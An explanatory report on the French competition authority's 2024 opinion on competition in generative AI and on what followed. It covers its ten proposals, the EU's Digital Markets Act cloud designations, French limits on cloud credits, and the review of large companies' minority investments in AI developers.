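# The French competition authority's recommendations on generative AI and what came of them

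## What the 2024 opinion asked for, and what force it has

On 28 June 2024 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on competition in generative AI, the kind of artificial intelligence that produces text, images, sound or video. *Opinion 24-A-05* (2024) makes ten proposals to the European Commission, the French government and several other public bodies. They stem from a worry that a few large digital companies, already strong in cloud computing, search and office software, would come to control generative AI as well. None of the proposals would change merger control law, and most could go ahead under existing legislation.

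The Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité) describes itself as an independent authority that protects competition in France. Besides deciding cases and reviewing mergers, it gives advice, and French law lets it open an advisory inquiry on its own initiative. It opened its inquiry into generative AI on 8 February 2024 and completed it in less than five months. About 40 parties and 10 associations answered its public consultation, which closed on 22 March. The Autorité also interviewed companies, government departments and other competition authorities, and in late May it heard Google, Microsoft, the French model developer Mistral AI, the telecoms company Orange and the start-up association France Digitale.

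The opinion mainly covered the upstream part of the sector (the design, training and adaptation of AI models) because the authority thought competition problems were more likely there. It dealt only briefly with consumer products and did not examine how AI might affect competition in the wider economy.

### What goes into a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can serve many uses. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output. A developer can then fine-tune the model by adjusting those weights on a smaller, specialised dataset, for example to make a general text model better at law. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Each stage needs computing power, and inference needs more with every added user, so each extra customer adds a real cost, which is unusual for a digital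 service.

The computing power comes from specialised chips, above all the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs. One company told the Autorité that training a state-of-the-art model of about 70 billion parameters took 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs for a few weeks. Developers program Nvidia's chips through its own software, CUDA, and the Autorité noted that no other software was fully compatible with them. Google and Amazon design their own chips. Most developers can't afford a data centre, so they rent chips from a cloud provider, typically Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. These providers try to attract start-ups with cloud credits, which are grants of free or prepaid cloud use. The Autorité found that the credits offered to AI companies were particularly high and that there were technical obstacles to switching providers later.

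Training data came mostly from public web pages. Developers feared that this supply would run short or that lawsuits by rights holders would cut it off, which would make private data more important. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns YouTube, and Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its data. Skilled staff were also scarce, since much of what they need to know can be learned only by working on large models. Microsoft had just hired most of the 70 employees of Inflection, a start-up. All this required capital, and companies in the sector raised about $4 billion in 2022 and over $22 billion in 2023.

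Then the developer has to find customers. A model marketplace, or Model-as-a-Service (MaaS), is a cloud service that gives customers access to several foundation models through one programming interface. Google's marketplace offered more than 130 models in 2024, including its own and other developers'. The Autorité described such marketplaces as emerging as the only way for developers to reach consumers and business users. This seems too strong, because the same opinion describes developers who reach users through their own applications, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT and Mistral AI with Le Chat.

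The Autorité feared concentration because the same few companies operate at nearly every stage of generative AI. A company like Microsoft or Google can supply a developer's computing power, invest in it, offer its models to customers and compete with it, all at the same time. The high upfront cost of training also favours companies that can spread it over many users and products, and feedback from those users helps improve the next model. The Autorité worried that integrated companies might withhold chips or data from rivals, tie their AI tools to products people already use, or favour their own models over others'.

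The Autorité also noted that the barriers might fall because of public supercomputers, cheaper training methods, smaller models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Open weights help a company that wants to fine-tune or run somebody else's model, but they do little for one that wants to train its own. The Autorité considered it premature to define markets or say who dominated them. It offered a forecast and evidence of conditions that favour concentration.

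### The ten proposals

| No. | Addressee | What the Autorité asked for | Legal basis | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | European Commission | Watch model marketplaces and assess whether to designate their providers as gatekeepers, the large platforms subject to special EU conduct rules | Digital Markets Act (DMA), Articles 3 and 17 | No, if marketplaces fit an existing category such as cloud computing; otherwise the DMA needs revision |
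| 2 | DGCCRF, the government directorate for competition policy, consumer affairs and fraud control | Pay particular attention to cloud credits in AI | Article L. 442-12 of the Commercial Code, created by the SREN Law of May 2024 on the digital space | No |
| 3 | The EU's AI Office and the French authority under the AI Act | Ensure that the Act does not hold back smaller companies and that the largest do not misuse it | AI Act, Articles 64 and 70 | No |
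| 4 | Authorities that enforce competition rules | Stay vigilant and, if necessary, use every tool to act swiftly | Competition law and French rules on restrictive practices | No |
| 5 | None named | Keep investing in supercomputers at European level | None cited | None mentioned; needs public money |
| 6 | Government and/or operators of public supercomputers | Study an open, non-discriminatory scheme for paying companies, with priority for research | None cited | None mentioned |
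| 7 | None named | Set openness criteria for models trained on public supercomputers | AI Act, as a reference point | None mentioned |
| 8 | Public authorities, in particular through the Higher Council for Literary and Artistic Property | Encourage rights holders to price data by use and to offer it in bundles | A mission from the Ministry of Culture | None mentioned |
| 9 | None named | Make public and private data available for AI, especially in French | None cited | None mentioned |
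| 10 | European Commission | Ask for more information on minority investments in the form that gatekeepers file about mergers | DMA, Article 14 | No; a stricter variant would amend Article 14 |

The Autorité de la concurrence wrote in its opinion that the proposals "for the most part" need no legislative initiative in France or at EU level. *Generative artificial intelligence*, its web page about the opinion, omits that qualifier in the heading over the recommendations. The qualifier is needed because the fallback to proposal 1 and the stricter variant of proposal 10 would both require amending the DMA.

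Relying on existing law saves years of legislative work, but the results then depend on what the addressees choose to do with powers and budgets they already have. The wording is also undemanding. For example, the Commission "should pay particular attention" to marketplaces and "could request" information. Proposals 5, 7 and 9 name no addressee, so it would be hard to hold anyone responsible if nothing came of them.

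### An advisory text and the powers behind it

An opinion of this kind is not binding. The Autorité said it was acting as an adviser and was not ruling on whether any practice was lawful. The opinion mentions Nvidia, Google and Microsoft throughout, but contains no finding that they infringed French or EU competition law. The Commission and the French ministries had no deadline to meet.

The opinion gave companies notice of where enforcement might come next. The Autorité said its staff would monitor unreasonable restrictions on access to essential inputs, partnerships involving already dominant companies, and tied or bundled sales.

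Proposal 4 differs from the others because it is addressed partly to the Autorité itself, whose enforcement decisions are binding. The Autorité put the most stress on its power to order interim measures, which apply while an investigation is still running. It can order them when a practice does serious and immediate harm to an economic sector or a single company, and in recent years it has often done so in less than six months. It considered these measures particularly relevant to AI because a dominant company in a market that is still taking shape may gain too great a technological lead before an ordinary case ends.

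The European Commission can also order interim measures under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main antitrust procedure law, but it must meet a stricter standard by showing an infringement at first sight and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Autorité attributed the Commission's sparing use of interim measures to this stricter standard.

Other tools can shorten a case or settle its outcome. A company may agree to a settlement, as happened in 2021 in a case about advertising servers. It may also offer commitments, which the Autorité then makes binding. In 2022, Google committed to a framework for negotiating what it pays press publishers and agencies for their content. When the Autorité checked compliance, it found that Google had used their content to train the model behind its Gemini chatbot without notifying them or giving them an effective way to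 opt out. The Autorité had thus already applied an existing tool to generative AI before the 2024 opinion appeared. If there is no agreement, it can impose fines and injunctions, such as an order to negotiate in good faith or change a platform's rules. The DGCCRF and the commercial courts can act against restrictive contract practices. The Autorité added that all of this works only if the authorities have enough resources.

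### How quickly the authorities have acted

An authority can hardly fail to meet proposal 4 as worded, since it can always say that it remains vigilant. A fairer test is whether authorities have used the tools in AI markets, and how quickly.

Enforcement on chips has been slow so far. French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023, nine months before the opinion. Stanciuc (2026), in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, reported that the raid was part of a broader inquiry into cloud computing and that a separate case about the chipmaker grew out of it. On 9 July 2026 Umberto Berkani, the Autorité's general rapporteur, told reporters, "We are nearing the end of the investigation." He gave no date for a ruling, and none appears to have followed by early December 2026, more than three years after the raid. That pace is not unusual for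 antitrust, but it is far from the swift action that proposal 4 called for. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures* cites a study for the Commission's competition department that put the average length of the department's infringement investigations at almost four years.

The Commission moved much faster against Meta, the owner of WhatsApp. On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced terms that barred rival general-purpose AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, from the interface businesses use to connect their systems to WhatsApp. The Commission opened an investigation in December. The ban took effect on 15 January 2026 and left Meta's own assistant as the only one on the service. In March Meta let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent in practice to the ban. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access,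 within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

That was about six months after the investigation began, close to the French pace despite the stricter EU standard. The Commission had used this power only once before under the 2003 regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The law firm Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) called interim measures a powerful but historically underused tool. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Non-compliance could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover.

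Meta objects that the Commission has given OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies free use of a paid product. Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" at the expense of the European businesses that do pay. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's executive vice-president for competition, answered the wider charge of overreach in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) by saying that Meta need only return to what it had done by choice until January. According to MLex's summary of the full decision, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them.

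The EU courts may yet disagree with the Commission's interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp. Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) described the appeal as a test of the Commission's rarely used power to issue such orders.

Even if the order survives, it probably offers few lessons for the problems at the centre of the 2024 opinion. Meta changed its terms on a known date, so the Commission had an earlier situation to restore, and doing so required no new engineering. Dependence on CUDA, by contrast, built up over years, and there is no earlier contract to bring back. The WhatsApp case also concerns how assistants reach consumers, which the Autorité had mostly left out in 2024.

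It took up that part on 17 July 2026, less than six weeks after the Meta order, in Opinion 26-A-05 on AI agents, which are software that can plan and carry out a series of tasks for a user with some autonomy. The Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, which presents the opinion, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of this market. The Autorité cited the order against Meta as a sign of competition authorities' "scrutiny" of integrated companies, which is a weaker claim than saying that existing tools work quickly. Much as in 2024, it said authorities should apply the existing rules in full and, where an innovation calls for more, turn first to soft law, meaning non-binding instruments such as guidelines. Most of the companies and organisations it consulted wanted a stable framework, and new rules take a long time to write in a field that changes this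 fast. If legislation proves necessary, the Autorité wants it made at EU level.

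## Bringing AI model marketplaces under the Digital Markets Act

Proposal 1 relies on the conduct rules that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets for large platforms. Under the DMA, the European Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for a particular service, and six months later a list of obligations applies to that service. The obligations apply whether or not anyone has shown harm, whereas in an ordinary antitrust case the Commission has to prove that the company broke the law. The Commission can designate companies only for the "core platform services" listed in Article 2, which include search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing.

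The EU adopted the DMA in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and its list of core platform services does not include model marketplaces. In its 2024 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence thought that some of them might still count as cloud computing services if the Commission read that category to include them. That reading seems natural, because Amazon Bedrock, Azure AI and Google's Model Garden all run on their owners' clouds, and the companies that buy models there are usually cloud customers already.

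### How the Commission can designate a service

The simplest route to gatekeeper status is through the size thresholds in Article 3 of the DMA, which presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if the company and its service are both large enough. The company needs EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it must offer the service in at least three member states. The service needs at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

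These numbers suit a social network much better than a business cloud. Suppose a cloud provider has 50,000 business customers in the EU and 3 million people who log in each month. One customer is a bank whose app runs on that cloud and has 10 million users. Those users deal with the bank and pay the cloud provider nothing, so they don't count as the provider's end users. The provider has five times the business users it needs but only about 7% of the end users. It would miss the threshold even if much of European banking could not operate without it.

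In such cases, the Commission can open a market investigation under Articles 3(8) and 17 and designate the company as a gatekeeper on qualitative grounds. It must find that the company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, that its service is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users, and that its position is entrenched and durable.

The gateway condition is the hardest to apply to a model marketplace. The Autorité said the Commission would have to check that the marketplace connects business users with end users. It probably does, because the DMA's definition of an end user covers companies as well as people. When Mistral AI sells a model through Bedrock to an insurer, Mistral is the business user and the insurer is the end user. The case is less clear when the insurer builds the model into a chatbot for its policyholders, who never see the marketplace.

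If the Commission decided that marketplaces fell outside every existing category, it could investigate under Article 19 whether to add them to the list. Adding them would require the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

### The cloud investigations and the DMA review

When the 2024 opinion appeared, the Commission had not designated any company for cloud computing. Almost 17 months later, on 18 November 2025, it opened the three investigations described in the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). Two are to determine whether Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Azure, although neither service meets the thresholds. Both companies were already gatekeepers for other services, so AWS and Azure almost certainly have too few end users, as in the example above.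 The third, wider investigation is to determine whether the DMA's obligations can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing.

The Commission left out Google. Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that preliminary evidence showed Google "playing a less important role for now". That may well be true of cloud computing as a whole, but it does not follow that it is true of model marketplaces, where the Autorité named Google as one of three providers that are major points of contact between developers and business customers.

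There is no sign that the French opinion prompted the investigations. Kirkwood (2025), in *Cloud Services Face Scrutiny Under the Digital Markets Act*, noted that the Commission announced them while EU leaders were meeting in Berlin for a summit on digital sovereignty (reducing dependence on foreign technology). Many companies and organisations had also asked for cloud services to be designated in the consultation on the DMA's first review.

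The European Commission published that review on 28 April 2026. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that the DMA "remains fit for purpose and does not need to be revised". Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* notes that the list of core platform services is unchanged and still does not include generative AI. The Commission also kept the criteria for designating gatekeepers. By then it had designated seven, for 23 services, none of them a cloud service or a virtual assistant.

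On AI, the European Commission found five recurring themes: interoperability, companies favouring their own AI services, access to data, dependence on cloud providers, and cooperation between regulators. According to the questions and answers on its *DMA Review* page, the obligations already apply to an AI service that is an integral part of a designated service. A distinct AI service might need its own designation, and the Commission will look in particular at the category of virtual assistants. That category would suit ChatGPT much better than it would suit a marketplace where companies buy models.

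So far the Commission has mostly applied the DMA to AI through services the act already covered. In January 2026 it opened two specification proceedings, in which it spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act*, the proceedings cover rival AI services' access to Google's Android operating system and the sharing of Google's search data with chatbot providers. The Commission has also left open whether to investigate if AI services need their own category, which is the Autorité's fallback.

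On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it was minded to designate both. It gave its reasons in the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026):

- AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU and have led the market for years.
- Their capacity and investment seem to have significantly outpaced those of competitors.
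- Their large customer bases appear to face lock-in and high switching costs.
- Their AI tools and partnerships have become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud.
- AI is raising demand for cloud services, and the two companies appear to keep a large share of the extra demand within their own ecosystems.

The last two points are close to what the Autorité feared in 2024. The evidence for the gateway condition is harder to assess, because the announcement gives little detail on how a cloud provider stands between a business and its customers. A bank's customers don't find the bank through AWS, though the Commission would presumably answer that the bank can't serve them without it. That argument stretches the idea of a gateway further than applying it to an app store or a search engine does.

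These findings were preliminary, and both companies had the right to see the file and reply. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of 2 October that the Commission planned to adopt the designations in November. Bloomberg's sources said the decision was still a draft and the date could slip. It is unclear whether the Commission adopted the designations that month. If it did, the two companies would have to comply by about May 2027.

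### A designated cloud and a designated marketplace

Designating AWS would automatically bring Bedrock under the DMA if, under the Commission's test, Bedrock is an integral part of AWS. If Bedrock is a distinct service, it would need a separate designation. The June announcement treats AI tools as a reason to designate the cloud services and does not mention model marketplaces.

In its opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), the Autorité de la concurrence welcomes the preliminary findings but still asks the Commission, in recommendation 3, to consider designating marketplaces that distribute AI models as core platform services. Its reasoning had changed since 2024, when its main concern was how model developers would reach customers. By 2026 it had found that several large companies both sell AI agents and control the underlying models, which could affect the terms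 on which rival agent makers get access to those models.

Even if marketplaces did come under the DMA as part of a cloud service, several of its best-known obligations would not reach them.

| DMA obligation | Effect on a model marketplace inside a designated cloud service |
|---|---|
| Article 5(2): no combining of personal data across services without consent | Applies, for instance where customers' prompts contain personal data |
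| Article 6(2): no use of business users' non-public data to compete with them | Applies; the cloud provider could not use data on a rival's model to improve its own |
| Article 6(9): end users can take their data elsewhere | Applies to data; unclear whether it covers a model the customer has fine-tuned |
| Article 6(10): business users get free, real-time access to data from their use of the service | Applies; a developer could learn more about how customers use its model |
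| Article 6(5): no favouring of own products in rankings | Doubtful; the DMA's definition of "ranking" leaves out cloud computing |
| Article 6(7): free interoperability | Does not apply; covers operating systems and virtual assistants |
| Article 6(11): sharing of search data | Does not apply; covers search engines |
| Article 6(12): fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access | Does not apply; covers app stores, search engines and social networks |

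Stan writes that the DMA would stop Amazon and Microsoft from favouring their own products and make them work with rival services. Both effects seem less certain for cloud computing. The obligations that clearly apply are about data, whereas a small model developer is more likely to worry about whether, where and on what terms the marketplace will list its model. Article 6(12) would help such a developer most, but it does not mention cloud computing.

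That makes the wider cloud investigation at least as important for model developers as the two designations. It covers interoperability, business users' access to data, tying and bundling, and unbalanced contract terms. PPC Land's *EU opens cloud gatekeeper probes for Amazon and Microsoft* reports that the Commission is to publish its findings within 18 months, so by about May 2027, and could then update the obligations by delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act itself, and the act takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. Article 12 of the DMA allows the Commission to use delegated acts to extend an obligation from some core platform services to others, so it could apply Article 6(12) to cloud computing without a full revision of the DMA.

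Recommendation 3 asks for much the same result. If the Commission designates companies for these marketplaces, the Autorité wants it to use the wider investigation to guarantee model developers and makers of AI agents access, as well as fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory visibility. Proposal 1 was less precise and only asked the Commission to pay attention and assess whether designation was possible. The Commission has done part of what proposal 1 asked, since it has assessed the cloud services, but it has published no comparable assessment of the marketplaces.

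### Whether AI needs these rules

According to Slaughter and May, some respondents to the Commission's consultation on AI thought firm enforcement of the existing rules would be enough, while others wanted to extend the DMA. A third group warned against intervening at all, because they considered AI strongly competitive and free of the structural problems of older digital markets.

The sceptics have some good evidence. The Autorité acknowledged in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had won a large place in the market for AI agents without controlling the whole supply chain, which is another reason to doubt its 2024 claim that marketplaces are the only route to customers. Developers also have good reason to offer their models on as many clouds as possible, and one that sells through three marketplaces depends less on each of them.

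However, OpenAI grew with Microsoft as its partner, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, so neither is a good example of a developer succeeding without a large cloud provider. Selling through several marketplaces also helps less if most business customers stay with the cloud they already use. Each marketplace is then the main route to its own customers, and a developer that loses its place on Azure can't easily make up the sales on AWS. The size of this effect depends on how many customers buy models from more than one cloud, or directly from the developer. The 2024 opinion gives no figures on this, though they would probably be the most useful evidence for deciding whether marketplaces need a designation of their own.

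According to Stan, Amazon argues that the EU already regulates cloud computing through the Data Act, a 2023 law that, among other things, makes it easier to change cloud provider, and that further rules could deter investment in Europe. Amazon has a point about switching. The Data Act abolishes the fees for moving to another provider from 12 January 2027, and the Autorité expected it to help competition overall. But cheaper switching does little for a developer whose model ranks below the cloud provider's own. Microsoft called the European cloud sector innovative, but an innovative sector can still lock customers in, and the Commission's preliminary case is based largely on lock-in.

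The UK's experience suggests that a regulator may get results without designating any company. The Competition and Markets Authority never opened the investigations that observers expected into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the UK's regime for powerful digital companies. Slaughter and May say that the threat of investigation alone spurred both companies to lower their charges for transferring data out and to improve interoperability. This supports a lighter approach to switching between cloud providers, though the concessions did not concern the sale of AI models.

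The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, called the DMA review a missed opportunity to deal with cloud and AI. The Commission replies that two years of experience is too little to justify rewriting the regulation. That argument is reasonable for most of the DMA but weaker for model marketplaces, because more years of enforcement against app stores and search engines won't settle whether the rules cover those marketplaces at all.

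### Cloud credits and the French limits

Proposal 2 deals with an earlier stage, when a start-up chooses a cloud provider. In it, the authority asks the French directorate DGCCRF to pay particular attention to AI when applying the SREN Law's rules on cloud credits.

In 2024 Google offered AI start-ups credits of up to $350,000 over two years, $150,000 more than it offered other start-ups. Microsoft offered up to $150,000. Amazon offered up to $100,000, and as much as $300,000 more to start-ups that used its own AI chips. Amazon had also begun to let start-ups spend credits on other developers' models, including those of Anthropic, Mistral AI and Cohere, which gives start-ups a reason to buy through its marketplace.

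One company told the Autorité that a single Nvidia H100, then the standard chip for generative AI, cost €30,000 to €40,000. Google's maximum credit, about €325,000, was worth roughly 8 to 11 of them, far too few to train a foundation model. The credits therefore matter most to companies that fine-tune or run models, and to very young ones. The Autorité worried that these companies would choose a provider for its credits and then find it hard to leave.

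Under that law, Article L. 442-12 of the Commercial Code limits cloud credits to one year and forbids providers to make them conditional on exclusivity. The economy minister can fine companies that break either rule. The two-year offer Google advertised in 2024 would exceed the limit. The article also prohibits making the sale of another product conditional on a cloud contract when that is an unfair trade practice.

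These limits only partly address the problem that the Autorité described. Some cloud providers' tools let customers build or fine-tune a model but don't let them export it, so a customer who leaves has to start again. A start-up can become locked in this way well within a year. Amazon's bonus for using its own chips is also hard to classify. It isn't explicitly an exclusivity clause, but software that a start-up has adapted to those chips may be hard to move. Special attention from the DGCCRF would be most useful in cases like these, where the wording of the law is ambiguous.

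Credits give young companies computing power they might otherwise be unable to afford, so a shorter period of free use hurts them too if providers don't respond by competing on price. The Autorité did not ask for a ban on credits. It had also warned in 2023, when the SREN Law was still a bill, that badly coordinated national rules could penalise companies in the French market.

It is hard to tell from outside whether the DGCCRF has followed proposal 2, because paying attention leaves little public trace until it leads to a fine or an order. The Autorité itself promised to be vigilant about a related issue, cloud providers favouring their own services. Article L. 442-12 lets it act on reports of this using its ordinary competition powers, so in principle it could take up a complaint about a model marketplace without waiting for the Commission.

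The SREN Law's separate rules on data transfer fees and interoperability expire on 12 January 2027 to make way for the Data Act. The Data Act has no equivalent limit on credits, and in 2024 the Autorité noted that no such rule existed at European level. The European Commission may still address credits through its wider cloud investigation. In *Roundtables* (2026), it announced expert discussions for 1 July 2026 on topics including the financial conditions on which customers buy cloud services, which could include credits.

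## Finding out about and reviewing large companies' investments in AI developers

Cloud providers also attract AI developers by buying shares in them. By the time of the 2024 opinion, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Mistral AI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. These were minority investments, which usually don't give the buyer control and so rarely go through merger review before they close. Under Proposal 10, the European Commission would collect more information about such investments but would not gain any new power to block them.

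### How a minority investment can affect competition

The Autorité de la concurrence called these investments essential to the development of AI and did not object to them as such. A start-up gets money and technology from a large investor, and the investor gets access to products it might not have developed itself.

An investment can weaken competition when the investor is also the start-up's rival, customer or supplier. An investor that earns part of a rival's revenue loses less when customers move to that rival, so it has less reason to compete for them. It may also stop developing its own model and use the start-up's instead, which leaves customers with one fewer model to choose from. If the investor buys models, it has a reason to favour the start-up over other developers. If it sells cloud services, it can ask the start-up to use only its cloud.

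An investor may also learn things that competitors normally keep from each other, such as prices, business plans and the technical details of a model. One company told the Autorité that a cloud provider that invests in a start-up could find out how its own competitors use the start-up's model, including their prompts. These risks grow when one company invests in several competing developers, as Microsoft did, or when several large companies invest in the same one.

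The Autorité inferred these risks from the structure of the deals and from what companies told it, and said that competition authorities had no clear information on the terms of the agreements. Public information about OpenAI was suggestive at best. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but the company soon took him back. Microsoft played a part in the outcome, although it had no formal power over the decision. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them."

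### The existing routes to review

An investment needs approval in advance only if it counts as a merger and the companies are large enough. Under EU and French law, it counts as a merger if it gives the buyer lasting decisive influence, meaning the power to determine the other company's strategy. A small stake can give the buyer that influence if it comes with a veto over strategic decisions or the right to appoint certain executives.

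In exceptional cases a company can have decisive influence over another without owning any of its shares. In 1991 the Autorité's predecessor found that Gillette had such influence over Eemland, which owned the rival razor brand Wilkinson. Gillette had no voting rights in Eemland, but it held bonds it could convert into shares, and its agreements let it influence how Wilkinson was sold. The Autorité also considers whether an investor is the only shareholder active in the industry and whether it has an exclusive contract with the company. It suggested looking at exclusive cloud agreements in this way, which could bring some AI partnerships under merger control. A company that fails to notify a merger risks a fine of up to 5% of its turnover.

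The deal must also meet turnover thresholds. At the time of the opinion, French review generally required the companies to have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €150 million, and at least two of them to have a turnover of more than €50 million each in France. An AI developer can be worth billions before its French turnover reaches €50 million.

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets national authorities ask the Commission to examine a merger that falls below the thresholds for EU review. From 2021 the Commission encouraged such requests even from countries that lacked the power to review the deal themselves. That year the Autorité asked it to examine the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. By the time of the Autorité's opinion, the case was before the EU Court of Justice, and the Court's advocate general had concluded that the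 Commission had no right to accept requests from countries without that power.

The Autorité decided to wait for the judgment and proposed no reform of merger control. It wrote that existing law could deal with most concerns until then, but that the issue would need reconsidering if the Court agreed with the advocate general. In any case, Article 22 covers only mergers, so it does not apply to a stake that gives no decisive influence.

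An authority can consider a non-controlling minority stake while it reviews another deal. In 2022 the medical laboratory group Inovie wanted to buy Bio Pôle Antilles and, at the same time, a minority stake in Synergibio, Bio Pôle's only private competitor in Guadeloupe and Saint-Martin. The stake would not have given Inovie control of Synergibio, but the Autorité took it into account when assessing the purchase of Bio Pôle. It approved the purchase after Inovie promised not to buy any Synergibio shares for ten years. The Autorité knew about the planned stake because Inovie had disclosed it.

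The remaining routes apply after a deal has closed. In its 2023 *Towercast* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a national authority may examine a merger below all the thresholds as a possible abuse of a dominant position. The buyer must already be dominant, and the Autorité had not established this for any company in generative AI. In May 2024, the Autorité applied the same reasoning to the ban on anticompetitive agreements, which does not require dominance. That case concerned companies that dispose of animal carcasses, and the Autorité dismissed it.

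The 1987 *Philip Morris* judgment is more useful for stakes that do not give the investor control. The Court held that buying shares in a competitor is not in itself anticompetitive, but can break competition law if it lets the investor influence how the competitor does business. This is more likely if the agreement also provides for commercial cooperation or lets the investor take control later. Many AI partnerships combine shares with a cloud contract, which is close to commercial cooperation. However, an authority has to know a partnership's terms before it can tell whether a case is worth opening.

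### What proposal 10 would add

Article 14 of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to inform the Commission of any merger it plans in the digital sector, even one too small to need approval. The Commission publishes a template for this, which covers facts such as the companies' turnover and the deal's value. Under proposal 10, the template could also cover the gatekeeper's minority investments in the same sector as the company it is buying. If Google bought an AI developer, for example, it would have to disclose its stake in Anthropic. Gatekeepers would then routinely provide the kind of information that Inovie disclosed in 2022.

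The main weakness of Proposal 10 is that only a merger triggers the report. A gatekeeper could buy stakes in five AI developers and report none of them, as long as it never took control of a company in the sector. The proposal also leaves out companies that are not gatekeepers, including Nvidia, even though the Autorité recorded concerns about its investments in specialised cloud providers such as CoreWeave.

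The Autorité mentioned a stricter option of amending Article 14 so that gatekeepers would always have to report such investments. To keep the number of reports manageable, it suggested conditions like those in a plan the Commission proposed in 2014 and later shelved. Under that plan, a company buying a stake in a competitor, supplier or customer would have had to report it if the stake was around 20% or more, or if it was between 5% and around 20% and also gave the buyer, for example, a seat on the board, a blocking minority in practice or access to commercially sensitive information.

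A hypothetical deal shows how much these rules differ. A gatekeeper that sells cloud services and has its own AI model buys 15% of an AI developer. It gets one of seven board seats, and the developer agrees to use only the gatekeeper's cloud. The developer's turnover is €30 million a year, €10 million of it in France, and its other shareholders are founders and investment funds.

| Rule | Result for the hypothetical deal |
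|---|---|
| Current EU and French merger control | No review in advance. The cloud clause might help to show decisive influence, but the developer's turnover is too low |
| The Commission's 2014 plan | The gatekeeper reports the deal, because the stake is above 5% and comes with a board seat |
| Proposal 10 | The gatekeeper reports nothing now. It lists the stake only if it later takes over another company in the same sector |
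| Amended Article 14 | The gatekeeper reports the stake, and the Commission could also ask about the cloud clause |

Even an amended Article 14 would only give the Commission information. An authority would still have to bring an ordinary antitrust case to stop the gatekeeper from using its board seat or enforcing the cloud clause.

### The Illumina/Grail judgment and the French plans

The Court of Justice ruled on *Illumina/Grail* on 3 September 2024, about two months after the opinion. According to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Sues EU For Investigating Run:ai Acquisition*, the Court held that the Commission may not encourage or accept referrals from national regulators that have no power to examine the deal under their own laws.

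The judgment soon affected the case of Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection staff and its licence to the start-up's technology. The Commission considered the deal a merger, but later that month the member states that had asked it to examine the deal withdrew their requests, and it took no decision. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which applies its own law, also treated the deal as a merger and cleared it.

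The judgment also made proposal 10 less useful. Under Article 14, the Commission passes gatekeepers' reports on to national authorities, which can use them to request a referral under Article 22. But authorities that can't review small mergers themselves, including the Autorité, can no longer request referrals of those mergers.

On 14 January 2025 the Autorité began to look for a replacement with the Autorité de la concurrence's *Public consultation on the introduction of a merger control framework* (2025). It offered two main options, which the Autorité de la concurrence described again that April:

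- a call-in power, which would let it demand notification of selected mergers below the thresholds, as authorities in ten countries of the European Economic Area already could
- a duty to notify for companies that earlier decisions had found to hold a degree of market power

The Autorité de la concurrence also noted that it could keep using antitrust law after a deal, without new legislation. In April it chose to continue work on the call-in power. Its *Merger control* lists what the power might include: a turnover threshold that companies can easily check, a link to France, a test for risk to competition and short time limits. The Autorité aimed to send the government a proposal by the end of 2025.

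Parliament has since raised the thresholds, so companies have to notify fewer deals. The increase was part of an economic simplification law passed in April 2026, and it took effect on 1 September, according to A&O Shearman's *Get set for increased French merger control thresholds*. The Autorité de la concurrence expects it to cut notifications by 20 to 30%. The Autorité supported the change because it could then spend more time on the most problematic mergers. It also said it was still working on the call-in power.

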